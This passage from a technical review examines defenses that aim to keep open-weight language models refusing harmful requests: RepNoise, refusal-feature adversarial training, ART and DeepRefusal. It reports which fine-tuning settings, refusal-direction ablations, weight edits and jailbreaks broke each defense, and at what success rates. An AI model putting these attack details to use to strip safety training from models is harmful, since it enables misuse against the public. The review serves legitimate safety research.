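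In the paper's terms, the mutual information between activations and answers can be low while $I(X;Z)$, the mutual information between the text and the activations, stays high. But if $I(X;Z)$ is low, the mutual information between activations and answers must be low too, because a model whose activations are independent of the text can't base its answers on it. Lowering $I(X;Z)$ should therefore be the safer strategy.

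The same problem appears in research on unlearning, in which developers try to make a trained model forget something. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports three methods that cut an image classifier's accuracy on forgotten classes to zero, but a linear probe on the same network still recovered those classes 70% to 83% of the time. A fourth method lowered the probe's accuracy to 46%, close to the figure for a network retrained without the forgotten data, which is a better baseline than zero. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) tests unlearning by gradient ascent in language models. When an attacker fine-tuned the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations, the model's accuracy on the forgotten material nearly returned to its original level.

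*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) used a crude test of whether edits had removed a memorized secret from a model. After the edits stopped the model from producing the secret, it was trained on the secret again. The secret came back within one to three steps, compared with two for the unedited model, so these edits had hidden the secret without removing it.

The natural way to measure the distance from noise is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probability densities. But a training batch contains only a handful of activations with thousands of entries each, which is far too few to estimate a density. Rosati and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead, which needs only samples:

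$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}[k(g,g')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,g)].$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are activations, $g$ and $g'$ are draws of Gaussian noise, and the kernel $k$ measures similarity, from 1 for identical points to nearly 0 for distant ones. If the activations follow the same distribution as the noise, the terms cancel. RepNoise combines several kernels. For a single Gaussian kernel, *Closed-form Expressions for Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Applications to Wasserstein Auto-Encoders* (Rustamov, 2019) gives formulas for the distance to a standard normal distribution.

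To minimize the MMD term, the activations have to match the spread of the noise as well as its center. In a one-dimensional example with the kernel $k(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$ and two noise samples at −1 and 1, two activations at 2 give an MMD² of 0.95. Moving both to 0, the center of the noise, lowers it to 0.35. It reaches zero only when one activation is at −1 and the other is at 1.

### Results on Llama-2-7B-Chat

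Rosati and colleagues attacked each model by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful BeaverTails samples at three learning rates. They scored the answers with a classifier trained on the same dataset and report the average probability it assigned to the label "harmful":

| Attack (learning rate, samples) | No defense | More refusal training | Gradient ascent | Adversarial loss | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
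| Before attack | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3×10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 3×10⁻⁵, 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 6×10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 6×10⁻⁵, 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 8×10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| 8×10⁻⁵, 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.12 |

The adversarial loss is gradient ascent plus the term that preserves safe answers. It helps against the weakest attack but fails against stronger ones. RepNoise also did better than Security Vectors, which still reached 0.66 under the strongest attack even though it requires the defender to control the attacker's training run.

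Even RepNoise falls slightly short of the stricter of two standards in the immunization paper, under which the threshold is the model's harmfulness before any attack, here 0.05. Under the laxer standard, the defended model only has to be less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack, and the researchers had written that they would not consider this an actual defense. The main results table in the RepNoise paper uses the laxer standard. The choice of standard probably doesn't matter much for scores of 0.08 to 0.13, but it does matter for a defense that ends at 0.6.

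More refusal training gave no resistance, so the refusals in RepNoise's training data can't alone explain the result. An ablation study comes closer to the comparison needed to test the separability account, because it removes only one term. Without the noise term, the model scored 0.08 under the weakest attack, the same as with it, but 0.71 under the strongest. The noise term therefore contributes a lot when the attack is strong enough.

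Without the ascent term, however, the scores were 0.74 to 0.77, so noise alone gave no protection. At the weakest setting, where the undefended model scored 0.47, it made the model easier to attack. Rosati and colleagues suggest that noising may strip irrelevant detail from the activations and so make them easier to learn from. The result is hard to reconcile with a simple geometric account, because the term that most directly reshapes the activations did not protect the model by itself.

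The main table shows a best case for the defense, because the defender trained on the same samples that the attacker later used. But RepNoise also resisted attacks when the researchers withheld five categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violations, and attacked with 1,000 samples from each. Scores stayed between 0.00 and 0.14, compared with 0.40 to 0.81 for the undefended model. When the dataset was split randomly into 5,000 samples for the defender and 5,000 for the attacker, scores were 0.08 to 0.12.

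The model kept most of its general ability, losing about one point on benchmarks such as MMLU. It became more cautious with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Full compliance on these fell from 88% to 71%, mainly because the model gave more partial refusals.

The defended model could also still learn harmless tasks, such as turning descriptions of video games into structured records. A single training pass at a learning rate of 8×10⁻⁵ raised its word overlap with the correct records from 0.20 to 0.83, and raised the undefended model's from 0.19 to 0.83. This rules out the explanation that RepNoise moves the weights to a region where all training is slow, but it doesn't rule out a slowdown that affects only text resembling the harmful answers.

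### How deep the defense goes

According to Rosati and colleagues, RepNoise works because it acts at every depth of the network. It spread its weight changes more evenly across layers than the adversarial loss, which mainly changed the last layers. When the researchers fed each layer's activations directly into the output layer, they found that RepNoise had made harmful answers less likely at nearly every layer, while the adversarial loss had done so mostly near the end.

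They then tested the idea by freezing some of the 32 layers during the defense. (This restricts the defender, whereas the layer freezing that Lee and colleagues tried restricted the attacker.) With layers 0 to 10 frozen, the protection vanished and the model scored 0.72 to 0.73 under all three attacks. With layers 10 to 20 frozen, it still resisted the weakest attack, scoring 0.13, but scored 0.55 and 0.56 under the other two. Freezing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference.

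This fits the claim about removal reasonably well. If the early layers don't change, their activations on any text are the same as the original model's, so whatever they encode about harmful answers survives. An attacker can then retrain the later layers to use it. But the experiment only shows where the defense needs to change weights, not what those changes do. Freezing only the last layer also let the score rise to 0.67 under the attack with 10,000 samples, while freezing all of layers 20 to 31 gave 0.13. Depth can't easily explain why freezing one late layer would weaken the defense more than freezing twelve. Random variation between training runs may be part of the reason, since RepNoise's results vary a great deal.

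### Separability or content

Rosati and colleagues also plotted last-layer activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless samples along their first two principal components. After RepNoise, the two groups were still separable along one component, but the harmful group's spread had shrunk greatly along both. Rosati and colleagues interpret this as a loss of quality in the harmful representations, since they could find no meaningful structure left among them.

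The noise term explains why both things can happen at once. It pulls the activations for every harmful answer toward the same distribution, regardless of topic, and leaves those for harmless answers where they are. If the original activations varied widely along the plotted components, successful noising would probably produce a compact harmful cluster beside a harmless one. The activations could still indicate that an answer is harmful after losing all information about which harmful answer the model is processing.

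Separability can even increase. Suppose the mean activations of the two groups are 4 apart along some direction and each group has a standard deviation of 3, so Cohen's $d$ is 1.33. If the harmful group's standard deviation shrinks to 1 and nothing else changes, $d$ rises to 1.79. A standard probe would then detect harmful text more easily than before the defense.

RepNoise therefore mainly tests whether resistance depends on the content of harmful representations. It is a poor test of the separability account, partly because that account concerns how separable harmful prompts are, while RepNoise deliberately skips the question tokens and its analysis measures separation between question–answer sequences.

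A better test of whether RepNoise removes content would use BeaverTails' own labels, which sort harmful samples into 14 categories. If RepNoise does remove content, a probe should no longer be able to distinguish animal abuse from violent crime, even if another probe can still distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones. Rosati and colleagues published probe results only for the second distinction. For each layer, they averaged the activations within each of 15,000 samples, half of them unsafe. They trained a linear classifier on 80% of the samples, tested it on the rest and repeated this with ten random seeds.

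In the main text, the probe was significantly less accurate on the RepNoise model than on the undefended one, and it stayed that way after an attack. But that model was an earlier version with the ascent weight $\beta$ at 4, whereas the model in the main results used 0.001. The appendices give the figures for both settings:

| Ascent weight $\beta$ | Probe accuracy compared with the undefended model | Harmfulness after the strongest attack |
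|---|---|---|
| 4 | Clearly lower (p < 5×10⁻¹²) | 0.65 |
| 0.001 | Lower by 0.003 on average (p = 0.065) | 0.12 |

Probe accuracy barely changed under the setting that protected the model. It fell under the other setting, which offered little protection. The second column comes from a separate search over settings, so its $\beta = 4$ model may differ in other ways from the probed model. The successful model's resistance must have come from something this kind of probe doesn't measure, which could be the lost content or something unrelated to information.

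Probe accuracy stayed low after an attack on the $\beta = 4$ model, but Rosati and colleagues don't name the attack they used before probing. They identify a successful attack on RepNoise only for their plots of principal components and token probabilities. It is therefore unclear whether the low probe accuracy is evidence against the view that the separation RepNoise had reduced controls fragility. It would be if the attack had made the model harmful, because compliance would have returned without the separation. If the attack failed, we learn only that a failed attack didn't restore the separation.

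More surprisingly, an attack on the main model lowered average probe accuracy by a further 0.006, a small but statistically significant change. Rosati and colleagues suggest that RepNoise may have moved the weights to an advantageous position in the loss landscape, which is a different explanation from removal.

The attack used for the plots trained on 10,000 samples at a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁴ and broke the defense. Afterwards, harmful answers were about as likely as in an attacked model without a defense, but the activations had not returned to their original arrangement. The harmful and harmless groups had both largely collapsed onto a shared structure. By contrast, when an attack broke the adversarial loss, the activations returned roughly to their original arrangement.

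So the attacked RepNoise model produced harmful answers without recovering the old geometry, at least in two components of one layer. This is only mild evidence that harmful behavior doesn't need that geometry, because the learning rate was high and part of the collapse may be ordinary damage from training. Attacking an undefended model at the same rate would help show how much of the collapse comes from such damage.

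### The failures its authors found

Rosati and colleagues broke RepNoise in several ways before other groups re-tested it, and they put the warning "RepNoise Can be Broken!" on one of their slides.

**Higher learning rates and longer attacks.** The attack at a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁴ gave a score of 0.74, as high as for an undefended model. Text quality broke down only above 8×10⁻⁴, so an attacker has a usable range of learning rates. With a batch size of 4, the attack takes 2,500 steps, and it needs no more data or steps than the attacks that failed at lower rates. At 8×10⁻⁵, a second pass over the 10,000 samples was also enough for the attack to succeed.

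These failures are compatible with removal in a weak sense, because a model that had lost the relevant information could relearn it from the attacker's 10,000 harmful answers. But missing information can't fully explain the earlier successes. As a control, the researchers attacked a randomly initialized network, which contains no learned information. After 10,000 samples it scored 0.82 to 0.86, while the RepNoise model scored 0.12 or 0.13.

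Rosati and colleagues dismiss the random network as a control because it only mimics the harmful text it was trained on. That is a fair objection to comparing its answers with those of a real chat model, but the RepNoise model didn't even learn to mimic the text. Something in its weights must have slowed harmful training specifically, and "harder to learn" describes that effect better than "removed". *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), also led by Rosati, directly addresses the speed of harmful training.

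The main RepNoise results come from a single random seed, 42. Under the strongest attack, the score was 0.75 with seed 7 and 0.77 with seed 17. The paper is inconsistent about seed 17, which its text describes as more robust than the others. The data and objective were the same across seeds, so the objective doesn't reliably produce whatever effect RepNoise has on the activations.

The three models differ only in their seed, yet only one is resistant. Comparing their activations would be close to an ideal test of any geometric account, but Rosati and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

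Training the defense for longer or at a higher learning rate weakened it. A second pass over the defense data raised the score under the strongest attack from 0.12 to 0.78, and doubling the defense's learning rate to 4×10⁻⁵ raised it to 0.74. If resistance came from noising away information, more noising should help, or at least not eliminate the resistance. Using more distinct samples did help, which suggests that coverage of the harmful data matters more than training intensity.

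The results on other models also have a measurement problem. RepNoise appeared to protect Llama-2-13B-Chat and four small Qwen models, often with scores near 0.00, but Rosati and colleagues note that very low scores often mean the model's output has become incoherent. When asked whether one may steal corn from the roadside, an attacked Qwen model produced "corn corn is considered stolen by people who are eating corn". An incoherent model is no use to an attacker, but its low score isn't evidence that the defense removed harmful information while leaving the rest intact.

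**A shift to other harmful data.** HEx-PHI is the set of 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues used to grade their attacked models. Its questions resemble those in BeaverTails but differ in format and cover a few more topics, such as malware. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the defended model on 100 of them for 25 passes in batches of 64, or about 50 steps. The score reached 0.74, compared with 0.06 for the same attack with 100 BeaverTails samples.

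RepNoise therefore seems to have made it hard to learn text that looks like BeaverTails, rather than removing information about harm in general. Fifty steps is very little training, and the questions were similar in kind. The harmful HEx-PHI answers came from an attacked copy of the same Llama model, though, so they may have been unusually easy for the defended model to learn. When the researchers extended the defense with the other 230 HEx-PHI samples, the attack scored 0.01. The method can therefore cover new data if the defender has examples of it, but an attacker can choose data that the defender doesn't have.

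A larger shift produced the same pattern. A defense trained on BeaverTails gave little or no protection against training on toxic text completions, after which the defended models had toxicity scores of 0.63 to 0.68. At the lowest learning rate, the defended model was more toxic than the undefended one, which scored 0.40.

Perhaps the worst result for the removal claim comes from fine-tuning on data with no harmful answers. Qi and colleagues had shown that ten harmless examples of an absolutely obedient assistant are enough to weaken refusal. After ten passes over such examples, the undefended model's average harmfulness rose from 1.02 to 4.2 on a five-point scale, and that of a RepNoise model trained with $\beta = 4$ rose from 1.03 to 3.4. On Alpaca's harmless instructions, RepNoise did worse than no defense, with harmfulness rising from 1.16 to 2.13, compared with 1.02 to 1.68 for the undefended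 model.

Rosati and colleagues count both results as successful defenses, which seems generous. Ten examples of obedience can't teach a model how to commit fraud or write malware. If the defended model gave substantially harmful answers after fine-tuning on them, it must still have had the knowledge used in those answers.

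## Refusal-feature adversarial training

Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) is designed to make refusal harder to disable. It leaves the model's harmful knowledge in place, whereas RepNoise is designed to remove that knowledge so that an attacker can't use it. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) ablate the model's refusal direction, which they call the refusal feature, during training and teach the model to refuse anyway.

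The resulting models resist jailbreak prompts much better than models trained on the same refusals without ablation. The limited evidence from similar defenses mostly suggests that this advantage does not extend to fine-tuning attacks.

### Refusing without the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues compute the refusal direction at each layer from activations at the last token of the user's turn. Their ablation differs slightly from the one that Arditi and colleagues used. Instead of setting an activation's value along the direction to zero, it sets the value to the average for harmless prompts:

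$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{x} + \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}},$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$ is the mean activation on harmless prompts. Suppose the refusal direction points along the first axis, a harmful prompt has the activation (5, 2), and harmless prompts average 1 on the first axis. The reset turns (5, 2) into (1, 2). The first entry now looks harmless, so the model has to learn to refuse from the second.

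The choice of value matters because harmless prompts don't necessarily have values near zero along the direction. In Llama-3-8B their values are not near zero, and Yu and colleagues saw the model's performance drop when they zeroed the direction. Harmless prompts are closer to zero in a small Gemma model that Arditi and colleagues studied, which may be why zeroing did less damage there.

Refusing based on the second axis is difficult. The refusal direction is the difference between the two group averages, so if it points along the first axis, both groups must have the same average on the second. Suppose half the harmful prompts have the activation (5, 2), the other half (5, −2), and all harmless prompts (1, 0). After the reset, the harmful activations are (1, 2) and (1, −2), which average to (1, 0). Cohen's $d$ is then zero along every direction, and no linear probe can get an AUROC above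 0.5. But the network can still tell the groups apart by checking whether the second entry is far from zero.

ReFAT therefore trains a model to refuse harmful prompts when most of the usual linear separation between them and harmless prompts is missing from a layer. Some separation probably remains, because Yu and colleagues estimate the refusal direction from only 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, while activations have thousands of dimensions.

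The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -p\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log f_\theta(y \mid x, \mathbf{H}-\mathbf{R})\right] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log f_\theta(y \mid x, \mathbf{H})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ a refusal, $\mathbf{H}$ the activations on the request and $\mathbf{R}$ the refusal directions of all the ablated layers. The last term is the ordinary loss on harmless requests $x_u$ with helpful answers $y_u$, which preserves the model's general ability. Yu and colleagues set $p$ to 0.5, so the model is trained to refuse both with and without the direction. They ablate the direction only in the last three quarters of the layers. Because the direction changes during training, they recompute it every four steps.

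The training used LoRA adapters and made one pass over 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 harmless requests that sound risky. Afterward, the model runs normally, without ablation.

To save time, the training step omits the term that adds the harmless average back. The effect depends on how one reads $\mathbf{H}-\mathbf{R}$. If the code subtracts the whole difference between the group averages, which is (4, 0) in the example, then (5, 2) still becomes (1, 2). If it removes only the part along the direction, the result is (0, 2), and harmful prompts have a 0 where harmless ones have a 1. A model could learn to refuse whenever that value is 0. This can't explain the main results, though, because Yu and colleagues tested their models with the full reset, which leaves no such difference.

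### What jailbreaks do to the refusal direction

ReFAT assumes that ablating the refusal direction approximates the effect of a jailbreak. Yu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B with four kinds of jailbreak, ranging from automated searches to templates written by people. For the jailbreaks that worked, they compared the model's activations on each harmful request with and without the jailbreak. At nearly every layer, the average shift pointed against the refusal direction far more than expected by chance.

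Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found much the same with six kinds of jailbreak, all of which weakened the model's activation along the refusal direction, by up to 83%. The pattern may not be universal, though, because *HARC* reports that one kind of jailbreak activated the refusal direction in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B and suppressed the harmfulness direction instead. Yu and colleagues included the same kind of jailbreak but used only one direction, which may mix the two signals.

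A shift alone doesn't show that jailbreaks work by suppressing refusal, so Yu and colleagues also reversed the shift. They gave the model successful jailbreak prompts but reset its activations along the refusal direction to their average on the original harmful requests. This stopped nearly all of the attacks.

This is decent causal evidence, but Arditi and colleagues had already shown that adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests. Restoring it might therefore block a jailbreak that had worked in some other way. Yu and colleagues reply that the intervention left general ability almost unchanged, with Llama-3-8B's MMLU score going from 65.9% to 65.5%. That would be a good answer if the scores come from restoring the direction, but the paper labels them as results for ablating it.

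They also argue that ablation approximates the worst change an attacker could make to the activations. To check this, they ranked the refusal direction against 99 random vectors by how much each one reduced the model's preference for refusing. Directions from the last few layers ranked close to the worst case. This is a weak test, because a random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions will almost never lie near any direction that matters for refusal.

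### Results on three models

Yu and colleagues tested the trained models on 400 harmful requests, and averaged the verdicts of three automated judges. One of their comparison models had the same data and training but no ablation ($p = 0$), so it isolates what ablation adds. The jailbreak columns average the success rates of the four kinds of jailbreak:

| Model | Jailbreaks: no defense | Jailbreaks: refusal training only | Jailbreaks: ReFAT | Ablation: no defense | Ablation: refusal training only | Ablation: ReFAT |
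|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 16.6% | 16.5% | 7.8% | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.9% | 41.6% | 18.4% | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 34.8% | 26.5% | 9.2% | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

On Llama, extra refusal training did not reduce the average success rate of jailbreaks, but adding ablation halved it. On Gemma, ablation gave no added protection against human-written templates, which succeeded 9.9% of the time with or without it. When there was no attack, the ReFAT version of Llama gave harmful answers to 7.6% of requests, compared with 4.9% for the version given only refusal training.

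ReFAT's advantage over defenses that need more compute is also largest against ablation, the attack it trains on. Continuous adversarial training and latent adversarial training use gradients to search for damaging changes to the model's input embeddings or activations. On Llama, they reduced average jailbreak success to 9.2% and 9.0%, close to ReFAT's 7.8%, but ablation still succeeded against them 36.5% and 45.0% of the time.

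The method is cheap. Ordinary fine-tuning needs one forward and one backward pass through the network per training step, and ReFAT needs 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass. The two gradient-based defenses need 11 of each. A third defense, which searches for adversarial prompts as it trains, needs 2,566 forward passes and six backward ones, or about 1,000 times as many passes in total as ReFAT. (Yu and colleagues put the ratio at 1,700, which seems to count only the forward passes.)

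The effect on general ability was small. MMLU scores fell by 0.7 percentage points on Llama and Mistral and rose by 0.4 on Gemma. Mistral also became somewhat more cautious, complying with 88.4% of harmless requests that sound risky, down from 92.4%, but refusal training alone had the same effect. Many of the jailbreaks that still worked switched the conversation to another language or a colloquial style, very different from the English instructions that Yu and colleagues used to compute the refusal direction.

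These attacks used prompts or ablation at inference time, and none trained the weights further. The results therefore bear on claim 2, that refusal depends on this structure at inference time, but not directly on claim 4, that changing the structure changes how much fine-tuning a model withstands. Yu and colleagues don't report how well harmful and harmless prompts separate after ReFAT, so it isn't clear whether the training changed the geometry or only how the model uses it.

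Other groups have had trouble reproducing ReFAT's results. Coalson and Hong left it out of their comparisons because it has no official code and they couldn't reliably reproduce the published figures. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a similar method, DeepRefusal, which ablates one fixed refusal direction at random layers and tokens. When they instead recomputed the direction during training, as ReFAT does, ablation attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the fixed direction and the 10.4% that Yu and colleagues report for ReFAT.

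Xie and colleagues used fewer harmful examples and a stronger ablation attack, which succeeded 92.5% of the time on the undefended model, so their result isn't a clean failure to replicate. They attribute it to unstable directions, which often failed to control refusal when recomputed. The result still suggests that ReFAT's success depends on details that are easy to get wrong.

### Whether the benefit carries over to fine-tuning

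Refusal-feature adversarial training might help a model resist fine-tuning attacks. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri found that activations along the original refusal directions shrink during such an attack. If the attack works partly by suppressing those directions, a model that can refuse without them should resist for longer. But ablation removes a fixed feature, whereas fine-tuning keeps adjusting the weights until the model complies, so it will also act against any other form of refusal that survives. Arditi and colleagues disabled refusal in Llama-3-8B with about ten minutes of LoRA training on one GPU, without computing any direction.

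*HARC* directly tests a related defense, which couples the harmfulness and refusal directions. Its main experiments use only prompt attacks, but an appendix adds a fine-tuning attack on Llama-3.1-8B. Under prompt attacks, average jailbreak success was 9.2% with this defense and 15.7% with plain refusal training on the same data. The advantage disappeared under fine-tuning, where both models were back to the undefended model's level after roughly 160 harmful examples. Circuit breakers, which change activations more broadly, kept some of their effect until about 400 examples.

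This is some evidence against the separability account, since the method did change the angle between the two directions. It isn't decisive, because the researchers didn't measure that angle during the attack, which may have undone the coupling first. The researchers suspect roughly this, and think that a defense confined to a small subspace leaves the attacker with little to undo.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) provides the closest test of ReFAT's idea. It reports that defenses built to resist fine-tuning often fail against simple attacks that involve no training. In response, it introduces Abliteration-Resistant Tuning (ART), which trains a model against the weight edit that makes ablation permanent.

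During training, ART computes a refusal direction at every layer and tries removing each one from that layer's weights. It keeps the edit that makes harmful answers most likely. Writing $\tilde\theta$ for the edited weights and $\theta$ for the original ones, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\left(\mathrm{CE}_{\tilde\theta}(\text{harmful answers})\right) + 2\,\mathrm{CE}_{\theta}(\text{acceptable answers}),$$

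where CE is the cross-entropy, the ordinary language-modeling loss. (The code adds a small constant inside the logarithm.) Lowering the first term makes harmful answers less likely in the edited model. The logarithm weakens the push as this succeeds: at a cross-entropy of 4, it is a quarter as strong as at 1. ART then applies the gradient from the edited model to the original weights.

ReFAT's objective makes refusals more likely under ablation, while ART's makes harmful answers less likely through gradient ascent, a method RepNoise also uses. ART is therefore an imperfect guide to how ReFAT would perform.

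Kuo and colleagues first trained Gemma-3-1B with ART for 200 steps. The weight edit's success rate fell from 93% to 49%, but the model's refusal rate on harmless instructions rose from 0% to 11%. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with ART for 1,000 steps and tested it against fine-tuning as well. The fine-tuning attack made 20 passes over 1,000 examples, of which 100 were harmful and the rest came from a dataset of movie-review sentiment. The researchers also added ART to two existing defenses: TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, and SEAM, which is designed so that fine-tuning on harmful data damages the model's general ability.

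| Defense | Fine-tuning success: without ART | Fine-tuning success: with ART | Weight-edit success: without ART | Weight-edit success: with ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 76.8% | 99% | 65% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 73.6% | 98% | 78% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 43.0% | 83% | 67% |

ART alone had no effect against fine-tuning, although it reduced the success of the weight edit by a third. Adding it to SEAM had no effect either. The only sign that its protection extends to fine-tuning is the 7.4-point drop when Kuo and colleagues added it to TAR.

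That drop is probably larger than the noise from the choice of test prompts. The fine-tuning percentages are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 prompts, and at that sample size the difference is a little over two standard errors. But differences between training runs can be much larger, as they were across RepNoise's seeds. The combined model also had 1,000 more training steps than TAR alone, and Kuo and colleagues don't report a TAR model with those extra steps but no weight edits. TAR had already reduced Llama's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%, so some of the low success rate may reflect a damaged model. The study also used only one attack budget, so it can't show how much more training an attacker would need against the combined defense.

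Kuo and colleagues edited the refusal direction out of small Llama models and plotted activations after each model had generated 128 tokens. Harmful and harmless prompts separated most clearly in the TAR model, less clearly in the SEAM model and least in the undefended one. Resistance to the weight edit followed the same order. Kuo and colleagues take this as support for the idea that a strong defense needs to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

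The plots are weak evidence for that, because the activations were measured after the model had written part of its answer. If it refused, its activations presumably reflect that refusal, so a model that refuses more harmful requests would show clearer separation whatever its reason for refusing. In the undefended model, the activations for several harmful prompts also moved in among those for harmless prompts, yet the model still refused those harmful prompts. Measuring separation at the end of the prompt, before the model starts to answer, would be a fairer test.

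### Spread wider or trained harder

If the small gain with TAR is real, or someone finds a larger one for ReFAT, there are at least two possible explanations. Ablation might force a model to spread refusal over more directions, and this change in geometry would protect the model because an attacker would have more to suppress. Or ablation might just make the training examples harder, which would push the model further toward refusing without changing the directions that represent refusal. In that case, any sufficiently demanding training would also work.

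DeepRefusal offers some evidence for harder training. Xie and colleagues varied the probability of ablation during training on Llama-3-8B and measured both the success of an ablation attack and the rate at which the model refused harmless requests:

| Probability of ablation | Ablation attack succeeds | Refuses harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
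| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

More ablation made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often, as expected if ablation mainly strengthens a general tendency to refuse. But raising ablation from 0.3 to 0.5 cut the attack's success by 70 points while increasing refusals of harmless requests by only five. A general tendency to refuse can't easily explain that difference, so ablation probably also changes how the model produces refusals.

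Refusal can also move to a new direction instead of spreading across many. When Xie and colleagues attacked the DeepRefusal version of Llama-2-7B with the original model's refusal direction, the attack never succeeded. When they used a new direction computed from the defended model, it succeeded 36.9% of the time. A substantial part of refusal had apparently moved to this new direction, which an attacker could still remove. Such a move would do little against fine-tuning, because the attacker doesn't need to know the refusal direction.

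The study did not cover fine-tuning, so its results help explain what ablation training does but do not show whether it helps against an attacker who trains the weights.

### Refusal as a cone of directions

Refusal can spread only if a model can use more than one direction for it. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) show that many directions control refusal. They use gradient descent, rather than subtracting group averages, to search for a direction that suppresses refusal when ablated and triggers it when added, with little other effect.

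They then extend the search from one direction to a cone. A cone with $N$ dimensions contains every combination of $N$ perpendicular directions with no negative weights:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\mathbf{b}_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\}\setminus\{\mathbf{0}\}.$$

If (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a refusal cone, then (0.6, 0.8) also controls refusal, while (1, −1) lies outside the cone. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The weakest sampled directions became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew, though larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions.

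This rules out the strongest version of the single-direction premise, that only one direction can switch refusal off, but refusal could still depend on a single number. For example, a model might refuse whenever the two entries of its activation add up to more than 4. A harmful prompt at (3, 3) has a sum of 6, so the model refuses. Ablating any direction with no negative entries brings the sum down to 3 or less, so the model complies. Ablating (1, 0) leaves (0, 3), for instance, and ablating the diagonal leaves (0, 0). Adding any of these directions raises the sum and makes refusal more likely. The whole quadrant is therefore a refusal cone, even though refusal depends only on the sum.

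A stricter test by Wollschläger and colleagues partly answers this. They noticed that ablating one direction early in the network weakened a perpendicular direction in later layers. So they looked for directions that are representationally independent, meaning that ablating one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. They found several, each less effective than the one before. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating more of these directions together steadily increased the attack's success, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the usual difference-of-averages direction.

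Several separate signals therefore seem to contribute to refusal. But the toy model would produce the same additive pattern if two independent mechanisms supplied the two entries and a single sum determined the decision. The results are equally consistent with one decision that has several inputs and with several independent decisions.

If refusal needs all of its signals together, extra directions give an attacker more ways to break it, but if each signal is enough on its own, they serve as backups. Standard models look more like the first case, since removing one direction usually defeats refusal even though others exist. A developer who finds a cone of refusal directions in a model therefore learns little about how robust its refusals are.

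Yu and colleagues trained ReFAT models against the difference between group averages and used the same kind of direction in their ablation tests. Their evidence therefore doesn't cover the other directions in the cone. A model that can refuse without the direction they tested might still lose its refusals when an attacker removes a different one.

### The control that would tell them apart

Coalson and Hong's method is meant to give a model backup mechanisms for refusal over ten rounds of training. Each round finds a direction that controls refusal in the current model, ablates it together with every direction found earlier, and trains the model to refuse anyway. In the comparison version, each round ablates only the newest direction. Both versions use the same prompts, training objective and number of rounds, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of letting the model fall back on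 earlier directions during training.

On Llama-3-8B, both the model trained with cumulative ablation and the comparison model learned several directions that could trigger refusal. In each model, adding any one of five directions reduced compliance with harmless requests below 80%. But having several refusal directions was not enough to protect the comparison model. When Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions, it gave harmful answers 97% of the time, compared with 1% for the model trained with cumulative ablation.

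Part of this contrast follows from the design, because the last round of cumulative training teaches the model to refuse with all ten directions removed. It is also unclear what the model uses to refuse instead. Only the first five directions were noticeably active on harmful prompts, and the model still refused when all ten were removed. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may produce nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for directions would miss.

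The main experiments attack prompts and activations, not weights. The missing test is to fine-tune both models on the same harmful data, at several learning rates, and count the steps until each complies. If the model with cumulative ablation takes more steps, redundancy helps against fine-tuning. If both models take the same number of steps, but more than a model with ordinary refusal training, harder training is the better explanation.

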